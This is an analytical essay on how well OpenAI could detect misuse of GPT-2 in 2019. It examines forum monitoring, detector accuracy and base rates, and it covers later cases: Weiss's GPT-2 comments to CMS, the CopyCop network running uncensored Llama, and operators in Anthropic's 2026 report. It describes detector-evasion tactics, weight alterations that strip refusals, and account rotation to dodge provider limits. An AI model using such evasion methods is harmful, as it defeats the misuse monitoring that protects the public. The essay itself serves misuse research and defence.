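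Hughes and colleagues also found a decline in discussion, but they interpreted it in the opposite way from OpenAI. Threads about generating articles automatically peaked early and then became steadily rarer. The researchers argue that this may reflect success, because people compared methods while they were new and had less to discuss once the methods worked. They had read posts from before and after the peak, which gave them some grounds for choosing between this explanation and boredom. OpenAI may have had such grounds too, but it published none.

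Hughes and colleagues also rely on silence when they conclude that AI has not transformed the technical side of cybercrime. They allow that people may find a use for the tools and keep quiet about it, but they would typically expect tools, services or guides to appear on the forums before long, and they think anyone who could show real gains would win customers and prestige. They add that where the tools did change a business, the forums were full of posts about it. Because their method detected change in those cases, the lack of such posts elsewhere is more informative.

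Even so, Hughes and colleagues set firm limits on what forums can show. Anyone can join the forums they studied, so the posts reveal little about invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations or people who communicate only in private. Some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. The most effective users may also prefer not to publish their results. One forum member said of money-making schemes in general that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to themselves. Security firms had observed deepfakes being used to defraud companies, but the forum posts about this were mostly speculation, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups are responsible for the actual fraud.

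The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had about three months between releases and was not writing a criminology paper. But it suggests a way to check the 2019 finding. Hughes and colleagues set aside about 710,000 threads that matched the search terms but were older than November 2022, because they were studying what came after ChatGPT. Many of these threads will be irrelevant, since "model" and "prompt" have other meanings, and hate forums are not among the kinds of site the researchers list. But the Cambridge centre shares the collection under licence with academic researchers, who could count the threads about GPT-2 before and after each of the four releases.

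## Which misuse could be seen and which could not

Hughes and colleagues could search more than 100 million forum posts but could not see groups that talk only in private. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2. The model's text also often looked ordinary to readers, and the records that could have exposed a misuser belonged to companies and agencies with no particular reason to look for GPT-2.

### Three ways for misuse to go unseen

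Forum monitoring misses people who have no reason to post. These include programmers who need no help, people who use GPT-2 to write letters in a former partner's name, and groups that work for a state and discuss their plans on their own systems.

Misuse also goes unseen when readers take the text for human writing, because they then see nothing to report. For their first survey at Cornell, Kreps and McCain picked the most readable articles by hand. For a later one, they used stories without hand-picking them. OpenAI generated 300 with each of the three larger models, and a program called StoryCleaner removed debris such as stray advertisements. Solaiman and colleagues report that many participants explained away inaccuracies, and that even people who noticed errors or missing sources still cited the story's plausibility when they rated it.

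Even when a reader suspects something, the suspicion may not reach anyone interested in GPT-2. A customer who recognises a phishing email may forward it to the bank, and the bank may ask a hosting company to remove the fake login page. None of them needs to know what wrote the email. Shops hold the fake reviews, mail providers hold the phishing emails, and a government agency held the comments on Medicaid that somebody wrote with GPT-2 in October 2019.

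Online platforms hold the most useful records. Solaiman and colleagues list metadata (data about a message other than its words) that can reveal a malicious operation, such as how long someone took to write a text, how many accounts share an internet address, and who interacts with whom. Platforms already used such signals against human spammers. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because a new way of producing text would not be enough by itself to make large campaigns succeed.

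This is a reasonable argument about harm, but it also means that a platform can stop misuse of GPT-2 without learning that GPT-2 was involved. As these defences improve, people learn less about what wrote the spam. For example, a platform that removes 300 accounts because they all post from one address has dealt with a spam ring and doesn't need to find out how the posts were written.

The hypothetical seller of phone cases is hidden in all three ways. He tells nobody what he is doing, his reviews read like other reviews, and only the shop could see that forty of them came from one address.

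### What trace would have reached OpenAI

The table combines OpenAI's three tiers of misusers with the four misuses it named in February 2019. Each entry gives the trace OpenAI was most likely to have seen through the monitoring methods it described. OpenAI published no such breakdown, so the entries are inferences.

| Feared misuse | Low-skilled | Moderately skilled | Advanced persistent threat |
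|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Boasts or samples on a forum that OpenAI read | Shared code, or press coverage of a fake news site | A warning from an official or a security firm |
| Impersonation | Almost none, unless the person boasted | Shared code for imitating someone's messages | None, unless an agency that found it told OpenAI |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Calls on a forum to join in | A bot that its maker shared openly | A platform's announcement that it had removed a network, if it knew what wrote the posts |
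| Spam and phishing | Requests for help, if OpenAI read the spammers' forums | A tool for sale on those forums | None, unless a victim or security firm recognised the text |

OpenAI was best placed to notice faked or abusive posts by people in the two lower tiers. Even then, it would have seen those people organising on forums but not the posts themselves, which might appear on another site under other names.

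Impersonation was much harder to notice. It can involve just two people, and a victim who discovers the deception will usually want to know who did it rather than which program they used.

OpenAI could learn of misuse by advanced persistent threats (APTs) only if somebody else found it, recognised that a language model was involved and decided to tell OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the actions of these groups were "notoriously difficult to monitor and mitigate", so OpenAI was least able to see misuse by the groups it considered most capable.

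The sensitivity of monitoring is the probability that it detects misuse when misuse occurs. The sensitivity of OpenAI's monitoring may have been fairly high for a teenager who called for a raid on a well-known message board, but it must have been close to zero for a state's hackers who used GPT-2 to word a few dozen emails. OpenAI's general statements about misuse cover both cases without distinguishing them.

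### How well OpenAI could recognise GPT-2's text

A good enough detector would have made OpenAI less dependent on what people said. Anyone with a collection of emails, posts or reviews could have run it and measured what share GPT-2 had written, even if the senders never mentioned the model. OpenAI built several detectors in 2019 and published their accuracy.

| Detector | Text to recognise | Accuracy |
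|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, May | 124M, free choice of words | 88% |
| Simple classifier, May | 1.5B, free choice of words | 74% |
| Simple classifier, May | 124M, choice among the 40 likeliest words | 97% |
| Simple classifier, May | 1.5B, choice among the 40 likeliest words | 93% |
| 1.5B model's own probabilities | Text by GPT-2, choice among the 40 likeliest words | 83% to 85% |
| An early detector | Text by a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews | 76% |
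| RoBERTa classifier, November | 1.5B | About 95% |

The simple classifier used the words and pairs of words in a text. Half of the test texts were human-written, so guessing would have scored 50%. RoBERTa is a language model that is good at analysing text but can't readily generate it, and OpenAI trained it further to distinguish GPT-2's output from human-written web pages.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. In November, it judged that a detector with 95% accuracy was still not accurate enough to work alone and would need support from metadata, human judgement and public education.

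The percentages understate the gap, because a misuser can choose conditions in which the detector works poorly. The tests of RoBERTa's performance across model sizes and settings used passages of 510 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy passed 90% only at about 100 tokens, or roughly 70 English words. Many reviews and most social media comments are shorter than that.

The misuser can also change how the program picks each word. A detector that OpenAI trained on text generated with the 40-word limit scored about 99% on similar text, but about 50%, no better than chance, on text generated without the limit. Solaiman and colleagues largely solved this by training the detector on text generated with a varying number of candidate words. But detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on a larger model's, which is a problem when a developer publishes its models from small to large.

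Fine-tuning also makes GPT-2's output harder to detect, as the 76% accuracy on Amazon reviews shows. That figure comes from OpenAI's earlier work, and RoBERTa detected fine-tuned text better when it was trained on varied material. But a misuser can still fine-tune on texts that the detector's makers never considered. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade it. Someone with both the model and the detector can generate several versions of a message and send one that the detector classifies as human-written.

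People could not easily make up for these weaknesses. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which paid online workers did about as well as chance at telling human from machine text. University students who first went through examples together did much better. Limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words made its text easier for OpenAI's classifier to catch but harder for the human raters. A tool by Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues that shows how predictable each word is raised untrained readers' detection rate from 54% to 72%.

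### Why 95% is too low when misuse is rare

The main difficulty is the base rate, the share of examined texts that are machine-written. OpenAI tested its detectors on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but in 2019 humans wrote almost all the text on real platforms.

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, and one in 1,000 comes from GPT-2. Its detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It catches 950 of the 1,000 machine-written posts, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 human ones, which is 49,950 false positives. Fewer than 2% of its 50,900 flags are correct.

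In general, if the detector's accuracy on both kinds of text is *a* and the share of machine-written posts is *p*, the share of flags that are right is

*a* × *p* / (*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)).

| Accuracy on both kinds | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.99% | About 1,000 | About 100 | 91% |

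These results explain why OpenAI called for detection accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, a flagged post has an even chance of being machine-written. At 95%, moderators would need about 850 hours to check every flag for one minute, and they would often be unable to tell which flags were right.

The share of one in 1,000 is hypothetical and may be too high for 2019. If only one post in 100,000 came from GPT-2, even a detector with 99.99% accuracy would raise about ten false alarms for each correct flag. Small-scale misuse is therefore especially hard to find this way, and misuse is probably small in scale in the first months after a release.

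### A few flags across a whole network

Researchers at Middlebury found a way a poor detector could still be useful. They tested GROVER, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that both writes and detects fake news, on text from their extremist models. They did not train it on those models' output first, since an investigator who came across an unknown model would not be able to either.

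GROVER labelled only a small percentage of the text from the fine-tuned models as machine-written, but it identified human text correctly nearly 100% of the time. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that if a detector flags even 1% or 2% of what an actor or network writes, experts can reasonably suspect the use of a language model.

The reasoning depends on counting flags across a group of accounts instead of judging single posts. Suppose a network has published 2,000 posts and the detector flags 30. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, a network of human writers would get no flags on 2,000 posts about four times out of five. Human writers would be very unlikely to get 30, so the flags would be strong evidence of machine-written text, even though the detector may have missed nearly all of it. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts, human writers would get about 100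 flags on 2,000 posts, so 30 would prove little.

The method needs very few false positives, and "nearly 100%" is too imprecise to show whether GROVER achieved that. At 99% accuracy on human posts, it would wrongly flag about 20 of 2,000, or 1%. The Middlebury researchers called their results initial and their sample small, and they thought real-time detection of fake extremist text was still unrealistic.

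Such a check also requires knowing which posts belong together. A platform can group accounts by address, creation date or posting times, so Facebook, Twitter or Reddit could have run one in 2019 on accounts they already suspected. A mail provider could have done the same with bulk senders, and a government agency with the comments it received. Academic researchers could have tried it on public posts, but without the addresses they would have had to guess which posts belonged together.

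From May 2019, OpenAI had its own detector and could have run it on the forums it was already reading. It could have compared the detector's flag rate for individual users or threads with the rate for posts from before GPT-2 existed. A rise in flags would have been a reason to look closer. This would not have covered private emails, but it would have tested whether people were using GPT-2 on those forums, rather than only talking about it.

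### Text detection in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2019 figures apply to GPT-2 and are little evidence of how well today's detectors work on today's models. In 2019 OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew. Solaiman and colleagues explained that, in the extreme case, a perfect generator would produce text with the same statistical patterns as human writing, so a detector that looked only at the text could not tell the two apart.

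Investigators who published cases in 2025 and 2026 still used the text itself as evidence, but mostly when operators had been careless, for example by publishing remarks that a chatbot had addressed to its user. Operators know about such giveaways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the company that makes Claude, describes people who asked Claude to remove the marks of automated text and make it sound organic. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic pushed Claude to drop its usual formatting so that his news items would not look synthetic.

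In 2019, someone misusing GPT-2 had to improve its text by fine-tuning the model, changing its settings or editing the output by hand. A misuser can simply ask a model to improve the text in 2026. Anthropic has seen such requests because misusers made them on its own service, where it could read them.

### What a company can see when it hosts the model

Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to its section on influence operations, a social media site usually notices a campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see people choosing targets, planning and writing before then. Once the material leaves its service, Anthropic can follow it only through public sources and data from other companies.

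In one of the cases, a man in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh produced fake news in Bengali in support of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. From the activity on its service, Anthropic could establish:

- that he rotated through 29 accounts to avoid its limits and detection;
- that a program named "fake_news_3.py" sent the requests;
- that each batch consisted of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images to generate;
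- that he had made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories;
- that he intended to deceive, since he wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

The last item is worth more than any detector's score, because it settles the question of intent, which a text alone often leaves open.

There was less evidence about what happened next. Anthropic found matching videos on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, but could not identify every channel that had published the output. It found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience.

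If someone had run a comparable operation in English with a downloaded GPT-2 model in 2019, OpenAI would have had none of the items in the list. The operator would have had no accounts to rotate, and the program and its batches would have stayed on their computer. Only the published material would have been visible, on platforms where OpenAI was not looking for it.

Companies that host models also rely on luck and outsiders to detect misuse. Anthropic identified the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that follows Russian networks abroad. Three Iranian operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, services that disguise where a connection comes from, but their operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. A more careful group would have left less evidence, and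 Anthropic would have had no record of a group that ran a model on its own computers.

A company that hosts a model occasionally learns about misuse of someone else's. In February 2026 OpenAI banned an account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on wider "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to those reports, the staff also used locally installed AI models, especially Chinese ones, and the campaign against the prime minister had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

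OpenAI could not see the models being run locally. It learned of them because one participant used a hosted model for his paperwork. In 2019 OpenAI had no public service through which the staff of an advanced persistent threat (APT) group could have revealed their local models in the same way.

### How outsiders noticed a downloaded model

Outside investigators have found misuse of downloaded weights at least once, and in considerable detail. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Recorded Future, a security company that tracks state-backed hackers and propagandists, describes a Russian influence network that runs fake local news sites, fake fact-checkers and imitations of real media. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new CopyCop websites in 2025 and judged that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely ran them with support from Russian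 military intelligence.

CopyCop's operators used language models to rewrite real news articles with a pro-Russian slant. Recorded Future concluded that they were very likely running "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 on their own servers, with weights altered so that the model would refuse fewer requests. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama 3 models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Several clues led to this conclusion:

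- An invented article about a Russian attack ended with a note from the model, which explained that its rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.
- An article from February 2025 contained a reply in which the model said that its knowledge ended in January 2023 and mentioned a data format that the operator had requested.
- A web address connected with Dougan showed the login page of Open WebUI, a program that people use to chat with models on their own servers.
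- Dougan gave French media a television interview, and the pictures showed a script that called Ollama, a tool for running models locally.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased. He also mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.

The leftover notes are strong evidence that a language model wrote the articles, but a hosted model could have left much the same notes as a local one. The login page, the script and Dougan's remarks suggest that the model ran locally. Which model it was remains a guess. Recorded Future named two likely candidates based on Dougan's remarks, the models' popularity and the January 2023 date, although it gave March 2023 as the date for the closest Llama model. It noted that models are unreliable about such dates.

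The websites themselves were easier to connect. Recorded Future found dozens of them on shared servers and traced batches of French sites to the same throwaway email addresses. It had already been following the network for more than a year, and Recorded Future (2024) credits researchers at Clemson University with finding it first. The investigators therefore found the propaganda network before they worked out which kind of model it used. A search that started from the model would have had to pick these sites out of the whole web.

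CopyCop was also unusually exposed. Dougan talked publicly about his methods, which APTs rarely do. Recorded Future thought the altered models contributed to the mistakes, because the changes that stop a model from refusing requests can also make it worse at following instructions. Operators who used a better model, or who read their articles before publishing, would have left fewer notes behind.

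People who alter a model's weights often publish the result, which leaves another kind of trace. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an October 2025 study, draws on 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models whose safety behaviour someone had changed. It notes that there had been little evidence about how people alter and share such models. The repositories show which tools are available to a misuser, but not what anybody does after downloading one.

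An investigator in 2019 would have had fewer of these clues. GPT-2 continues a text rather than answering a user, so it would not have added a polite note about its rewrite or stated its knowledge cutoff. It ran from a command line and needed no login page. Its typical lapses, such as drifting off subject in a story, look much like those of a careless human writer, and a program like StoryCleaner could remove some of the more obvious flaws.

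Investigators could still have exposed a GPT-2 network through shared servers and an operator's boasts, as they did with CopyCop. But such investigations take time, and OpenAI paused for eleven to sixteen weeks between releases. A network that started using the 355M model in May could easily have remained undiscovered when OpenAI published the 774M model in August.

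## A use of GPT-2 on a government website one week before the final release

In October 2019, Max Weiss, a final-year student of government at Harvard College, used GPT-2 to write comments about Medicaid and submitted them to a federal agency's website. Weiss (2019), in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, describes how he did this to find out whether the website would accept the comments and whether anyone could tell that a machine had written them. He sent the last one six days before OpenAI released the 1.5B model and said that it had seen no instances of misuse, so his experiment also tested OpenAI's monitoring.

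### The target

American federal agencies must consider public comments before they settle many of their rules, and they must accept those comments online. In October 2019 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) was collecting comments on Idaho's application for a waiver, meaning permission to depart from federal Medicaid rules. The state wanted to require recipients to report whether they were working. Courts had already blocked similar plans in Kentucky, Arkansas and New Hampshire, and Weiss notes that this was partly because those states had neglected public comments. Comments on the Idaho plan could therefore affect the outcome.

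According to the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*, Weiss had worked for Medicaid expansion the previous summer. He and his colleagues spent a lot of time gathering good comments from constituents, and it occurred to him that a program could produce them instead. Most of the websites he looked at had only a text box and a submit button.

### How Weiss made and sent the comments

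Weiss fine-tuned the 124M model in a free online workspace from Google, using code that a programmer, Max Woolf, had published in August. He trained it on the comments that people had sent to CMS about earlier waivers in 17 states, all of which proposed work requirements like Idaho's. CMS offers these comments for download.

He removed duplicates and broke up the standard letters that advocacy groups give their supporters to send. He also replaced the names of the other states, their major cities and their governors with Idaho, Boise and Little, the surname of Idaho's governor.

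| Step | Comments |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from earlier waivers | 18,896 |
| Used for fine-tuning, after cleaning and splitting | 23,472 |
| Generated by the fine-tuned model | 179,034 |
| Read by Weiss | 2,082 |
| Chosen and submitted | 1,001 |

Most of the chosen comments opposed the waiver, just as most of the older comments had opposed the waivers they addressed. Some made legal and financial arguments that had come up in other states. Others told personal stories, including one that began "I have been a social worker for over 35 years in ID."

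Weiss rejected about half of the comments he read because they were incoherent or irrelevant. This fits Solaiman and colleagues' caveat that getting convincing messages out of a language model consistently "without significant human oversight is still difficult". But reading 2,082 comments at ten seconds each takes less than six hours. Weiss thought software could do the filtering by checking for key terms and spelling, though he did not try it.

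Weiss's program then opened the agency's form, entered a comment, submitted it, waited a random time and started again. It sent the first comment on the afternoon of 26 October and the last on the evening of 30 October. After 897 comments the site stopped loading, and Weiss concluded that CMS, or a company that delivers its web pages, had blocked his address. He sent the remaining 104 comments through 20 other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. He reports the error ERR_ADDRESS_IN_USE, which the Chrome browser usually shows for a fault on the user's own computer, so possibly nobody had blocked him.

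The 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that CMS received. Weiss had limited himself to about a thousand to avoid overwhelming the site, and he estimated that such an operation would cost less than $100. On Monday 4 November, the first working day after the comment period closed, he told CMS what he had done and withdrew the comments. He had ended each comment with one of ten short tags so that the agency could find them.

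### Whether readers could tell

Weiss tested whether people could tell GPT-2's comments from human ones by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers first classified six comments, including three from his model that were obviously incoherent or off-topic. Of the 198 people who finished the survey, 108 classified at least five of the six correctly, and Weiss counted only their answers. Each of them then judged 20 comments from a pool of 100, half written by GPT-2 and half by people who had written to CMS about Idaho. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

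Respondents correctly identified 31.11% of the GPT-2 comments and 66.67% of the human ones, so they judged 69% of the GPT-2 comments to be human, about the same share as for the human comments. They often mistook human comments for a bot's when the commenter had written in capitals, confused Medicaid with Medicare or left "[Insert Comment Here]" in a form letter.

The survey shows that people who spend an average of 13.5 seconds on each short comment cannot tell the machine's comments from the others. It does not show how well an official would have done with all 1,810 comments and a week to compare them. Weiss also reports no test with an automatic detector, so the claim in his title goes a little beyond his evidence. In *Investigation Plan*, a companion piece, he proposed checking whether anyone could recognise the fakes by comparing them with the older comments used for training, which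 CMS had on its own website. Weiss published both sets of comments, so other researchers could also run OpenAI's November detector on them.

CMS could have found the operation more simply by counting comments per address, without reading them, because 897 comments about Idaho came from one university address in Massachusetts within about three days. Weiss instead recommended CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles websites use to keep programs out. The Harvard Gazette quotes Latanya Sweeney, the editor of the journal that published his study, as saying that several groups within the federal government were making changes because of it.

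### What OpenAI could have noticed

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI releases the 124M model |
| 26 October | Weiss's program submits its first comment |
| 30 October | It submits the last |
| 2 November | The comment period closes |
| 4 November | Weiss informs CMS |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the 1.5B model and reports no instances of misuse |
| 17 or 18 December | Weiss's study appears (he gives both dates) |

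CMS posted the comments on a public website, but they did not mention GPT-2 and were not on a forum where people discuss disinformation.

Woolf's fine-tuning code was public, but people could use it to write poems as easily as fake comments, so it would not have looked malicious to OpenAI. Weiss kept his submission program private, and even after publication he offered it only to scholars who asked. Nothing in his account suggests that he asked for help or discussed the idea on a forum.

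The case also weakens OpenAI's argument that people who knew little about machine learning were unlikely to carry out a serious attack. Weiss called himself "a very novice coder" in the Harvard Gazette. He had taken a programming class and done several projects of his own, but he did not need to know how fine-tuning works because he used code he found online. With it, he supplied more than half of the comments on a real government decision.

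So somebody could use the smallest of the four models at scale, on a real target, without producing any of the signs OpenAI was looking for. This is direct evidence that the monitoring had low sensitivity to this kind of use, though the evidence has several limits.

Weiss's operation is a single case, so it cannot show how often people used GPT-2 this way. Any other cases would be hard to count, because the public knows about this one only through Weiss. OpenAI also had only ten days between the first comment and its announcement, and may have written its statement about misuse before Weiss began. Monitoring that missed a four-day operation in the week after it started might still have caught one that ran for six months.

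There is also no evidence on whether OpenAI knew about this use. Weiss cites OpenAI's November post but does not mention contacting the company, and CMS had no obvious reason to tell OpenAI what he had reported.

Weiss meant no harm, and unlike a lobbyist who leaves such comments in place, he removed his before CMS could rely on them. If intent decides what counts as misuse, this was research, and OpenAI's statement would have been true even if the company had known about the comments. Others will disagree, because nobody at CMS had agreed to take part in a study, and for up to nine days an official record contained invented illnesses and careers.

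This disagreement affects OpenAI's count of misuse cases but has almost no bearing on how well OpenAI searched for them. A lobbyist using the same method would have left the same traces as Weiss, except for the tags and the message to CMS.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, still reported no successful deployments five months after Weiss published. OpenAI may have left him out because he was a researcher, or because the paper was describing only forums and chat groups.

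### What GPT-2 added to an old trick

People had flooded a comment period before GPT-2 existed. Between April and October 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Weiss cites an analysis by Jeff Kao, who found that bots had generated more than 21 million of them by simple word replacement.

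The method varies a sentence by substituting alternatives for each of its parts. In one campaign of 1.3 million comments, a sentence had eight parts with three alternatives each, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to" for the opening. That gives 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, versions of the sentence, and a comment made of several such sentences can take millions of forms. Some senders used other people's names and addresses, and ten comments were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley".

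About 17 million of the 22 million comments supported repeal. After researchers removed the likely fakes, about 800,000 remained, and by some estimates more than 99% of those opposed repeal. The FCC voted three to two for repeal in December 2017.

The 2017 method could have been used to flood the Idaho consultation on a far larger scale than Weiss attempted. GPT-2 made his comments hard to tell apart from real ones afterwards. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), an article on the experiment, explains that researchers could pick out the 2017 fakes fairly easily because they repeated the same base comment with a few words changed. Kao could find the pattern of alternatives and sort the comments by it. Weiss's comments had no such pattern and resembled the thousands of real comments on which he had trained the model.

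This limits what the case shows about the danger of GPT-2. An attacker who cares only about volume gains little from the model. It helps someone who expects investigators to look through the comments later, and it helps most in a small consultation like Idaho's, where a thousand comments are enough to form a majority and one person can check them all by hand.

### Searching for GPT-2's text afterwards

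Weiss knew exactly which comments were his, but other researchers had to infer from texts what had produced them. Three groups did this, and their results give some idea of whether OpenAI missed other uses in 2019.

For *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) collected tweets from 23 Twitter bots that imitated 17 real people. Ten of the bots used GPT-2 and had posted 3,711 of the collected tweets. OpenAI had named imitating real people as a danger in February 2019, and these bots did so. The researchers also found published code for five of them. But they had found the bots by searching for terms such as "GPT-2", and kept only accounts whose profile or linked pages said that a program wrote the tweets. Accounts that disclose this are closer to parody than to fraud, and Fagni and colleagues wrote that there was "still no misuse episode" involving such texts.

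The researchers' collection cannot show whether anyone was secretly running GPT-2 accounts, because their search method excluded such accounts. They also found that these accounts would be hard to detect. Their best detector was right about 90% of the time on the whole collection, but all 13 detectors they tried had trouble with tweets by GPT-2. The researchers wrote in 2020 that the tweets came from the previous few months, so most probably date from after OpenAI's final release.

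In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google (2020) called OpenAI's findings on GPT-2's use "mostly qualitative and high-level in nature". They ran OpenAI's detector on 500 million English web pages and found that the share with high scores jumped at the beginning of 2019.

The jump is unlikely to be the result of GPT-2 misuse that OpenAI overlooked, although Bahri and colleagues suggested that the spread of fast, realistic text generators might explain it. OpenAI released the smallest model in the middle of February. To cause the jump, people would have had to fill a noticeable part of the web with its output within weeks.

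The detector is a poor guide here too. It was right 85% of the time on a test set that was half GPT-2 text, and if it erred as often on human pages, it would wrongly flag about 75 million of the 500 million. Bahri and colleagues mainly used it to find badly written pages. On a sample of pages, its scores agreed quite well with two people's ratings of language quality, and better than a spam detector's scores did. A high score may therefore mean only that a page is incoherent.

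They then read the pages with the highest scores. They found text that someone seemed to have machine-translated into another language and back, strings of keywords meant to attract search engines, nonsense hidden in pornographic pages, and sites selling essays to students. Some of this is plainly deceptive, but they identified none of it as GPT-2's work. They also thought that if programs had written some of the essay pages, those programs might not have been neural language models.

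The third group found its texts through their odd vocabulary. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, noticed scientific papers that used "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "irregular timberland" for random forest, a standard statistical method. Many came from one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The group ran a version of OpenAI's detector on the abstracts of 389 papers that the journal's editors had accepted in less than 30 days, and on several comparison sets.

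| Abstracts | Number | Scored 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly accepted papers in the journal, 2021 | 389 | 81% |
| Earlier papers in the same journal, accepted more slowly | 50 | 16% |
| Papers in well-edited mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics papers, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese papers translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Papers from the same publisher across all fields, 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |

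A score of 0.9 means that the detector gives a 90% probability that the text is machine-written. The difference between 81% and 3% is far too large to be chance, and something was clearly wrong at the journal. By July 2021 its publisher, Elsevier, had issued warnings about six special issues.

The two translated sets show why this is weak evidence of GPT-2. Google Translate alone raised the share of high scores from none to a fifth, so the detector also gives high scores to some text that other programs have altered. It was also erratic on single passages, giving one garbled paragraph 99.98% and another in the same paper, which made no more sense, 1.5%. Cabanac and colleagues complained that OpenAI had published its detector's accuracy without saying how often it wrongly flagged human text or missed machine-generated text.

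They also found a more likely source for the odd phrases. When they tried Spinbot, a free website that had been rewriting text for about a decade, it turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness" and reproduced the other phrases on their list. Spinbot swaps words for synonyms, much as the bots that wrote to the FCC in 2017 did.

Padding a paper with disguised copies of other people's work defrauds editors and readers. It is unknown whether GPT-2 was used to write any of the suspicious papers that Cabanac and colleagues examined. They mention only a 2019 report that someone had retrained GPT-2 on medical abstracts, which would have created a tool but would not itself be a use. The papers appeared from late 2020 onwards, a year after OpenAI's final release, so even proof that GPT-2 had written them would not show that OpenAI had overlooked anything in 2019.

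## How much a finding of no misuse should change an estimate

The later searches of tweets, web pages and scientific papers found no secret misuse of GPT-2 in 2019, but they could easily have missed it, as could OpenAI's own monitoring. How much OpenAI's finding of no misuse should lower an estimate depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it occurred.

### When finding nothing is evidence

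A similar problem arises in clinical trials. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the treatments work equally well, but usually the trial was too small to tell. One example compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100. If one treatment really was better by the amount that mattered to them, they had a 5% chance of getting a significant result. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

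Such mistakes can delay good treatments. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect. When researchers pooled all the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

Philosophers of science have replied that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to the title of Altman and Bland's paper. Suppose a sign is more likely to turn up if a claim is true than if it is false. Then failing to find the sign is more likely if the claim is false, so someone who looks and finds nothing should believe the claim a little less. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk has good reason to think there is none, but they learn nothing from seeing no salmonella, because it is invisible to the naked eye.

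The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. By convention, researchers set their tests so that about 5% of trials give a significant result even when the treatments are equally good. The trial of 100 patients would therefore have found no significant difference about 95% of the time whether or not one treatment was better. The likelihood ratio was about 1, so applying the philosophers' rule to that trial leads to the same conclusion that Altman and Bland reached.

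The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence" to ask first whether there is any information, and then how large an effect the data can't rule out. They made the second point again in a 2004 letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, about a study whose researchers had declared that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections. The study's data were compatible with an 18-point reduction in risk, and the researchers had been looking for a 25-point reduction.

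### The updating rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for OpenAI's monitoring that uses two numbers, the prior (the probability someone gives to misuse before hearing the result) and the sensitivity of the monitoring, *s*. The simplest version assumes that OpenAI never reports misuse where there is none. The values below are invented because nobody has measured either number.

If people misused the model in 300 of 1,000 releases like GPT-2's, the prior probability of misuse would be 30%. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the developer would notice misuse in 180 of those 300 cases and miss it in 120. It would also find nothing in the 700 cases without misuse, so it would report a null result 820 times. Misuse would have taken place in 120 of those 820 cases, so the posterior, the probability of misuse after a null result, would be about 15%.

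If the only possible misusers are state hackers, the sensitivity might be 0.05, because such groups don't discuss their work in public. The developer then notices 15 cases, misses 285 and reports a null result 985 times. The posterior is 285 out of 985, or about 29%, so learning that OpenAI found nothing hardly changes the initial estimate of 30%.

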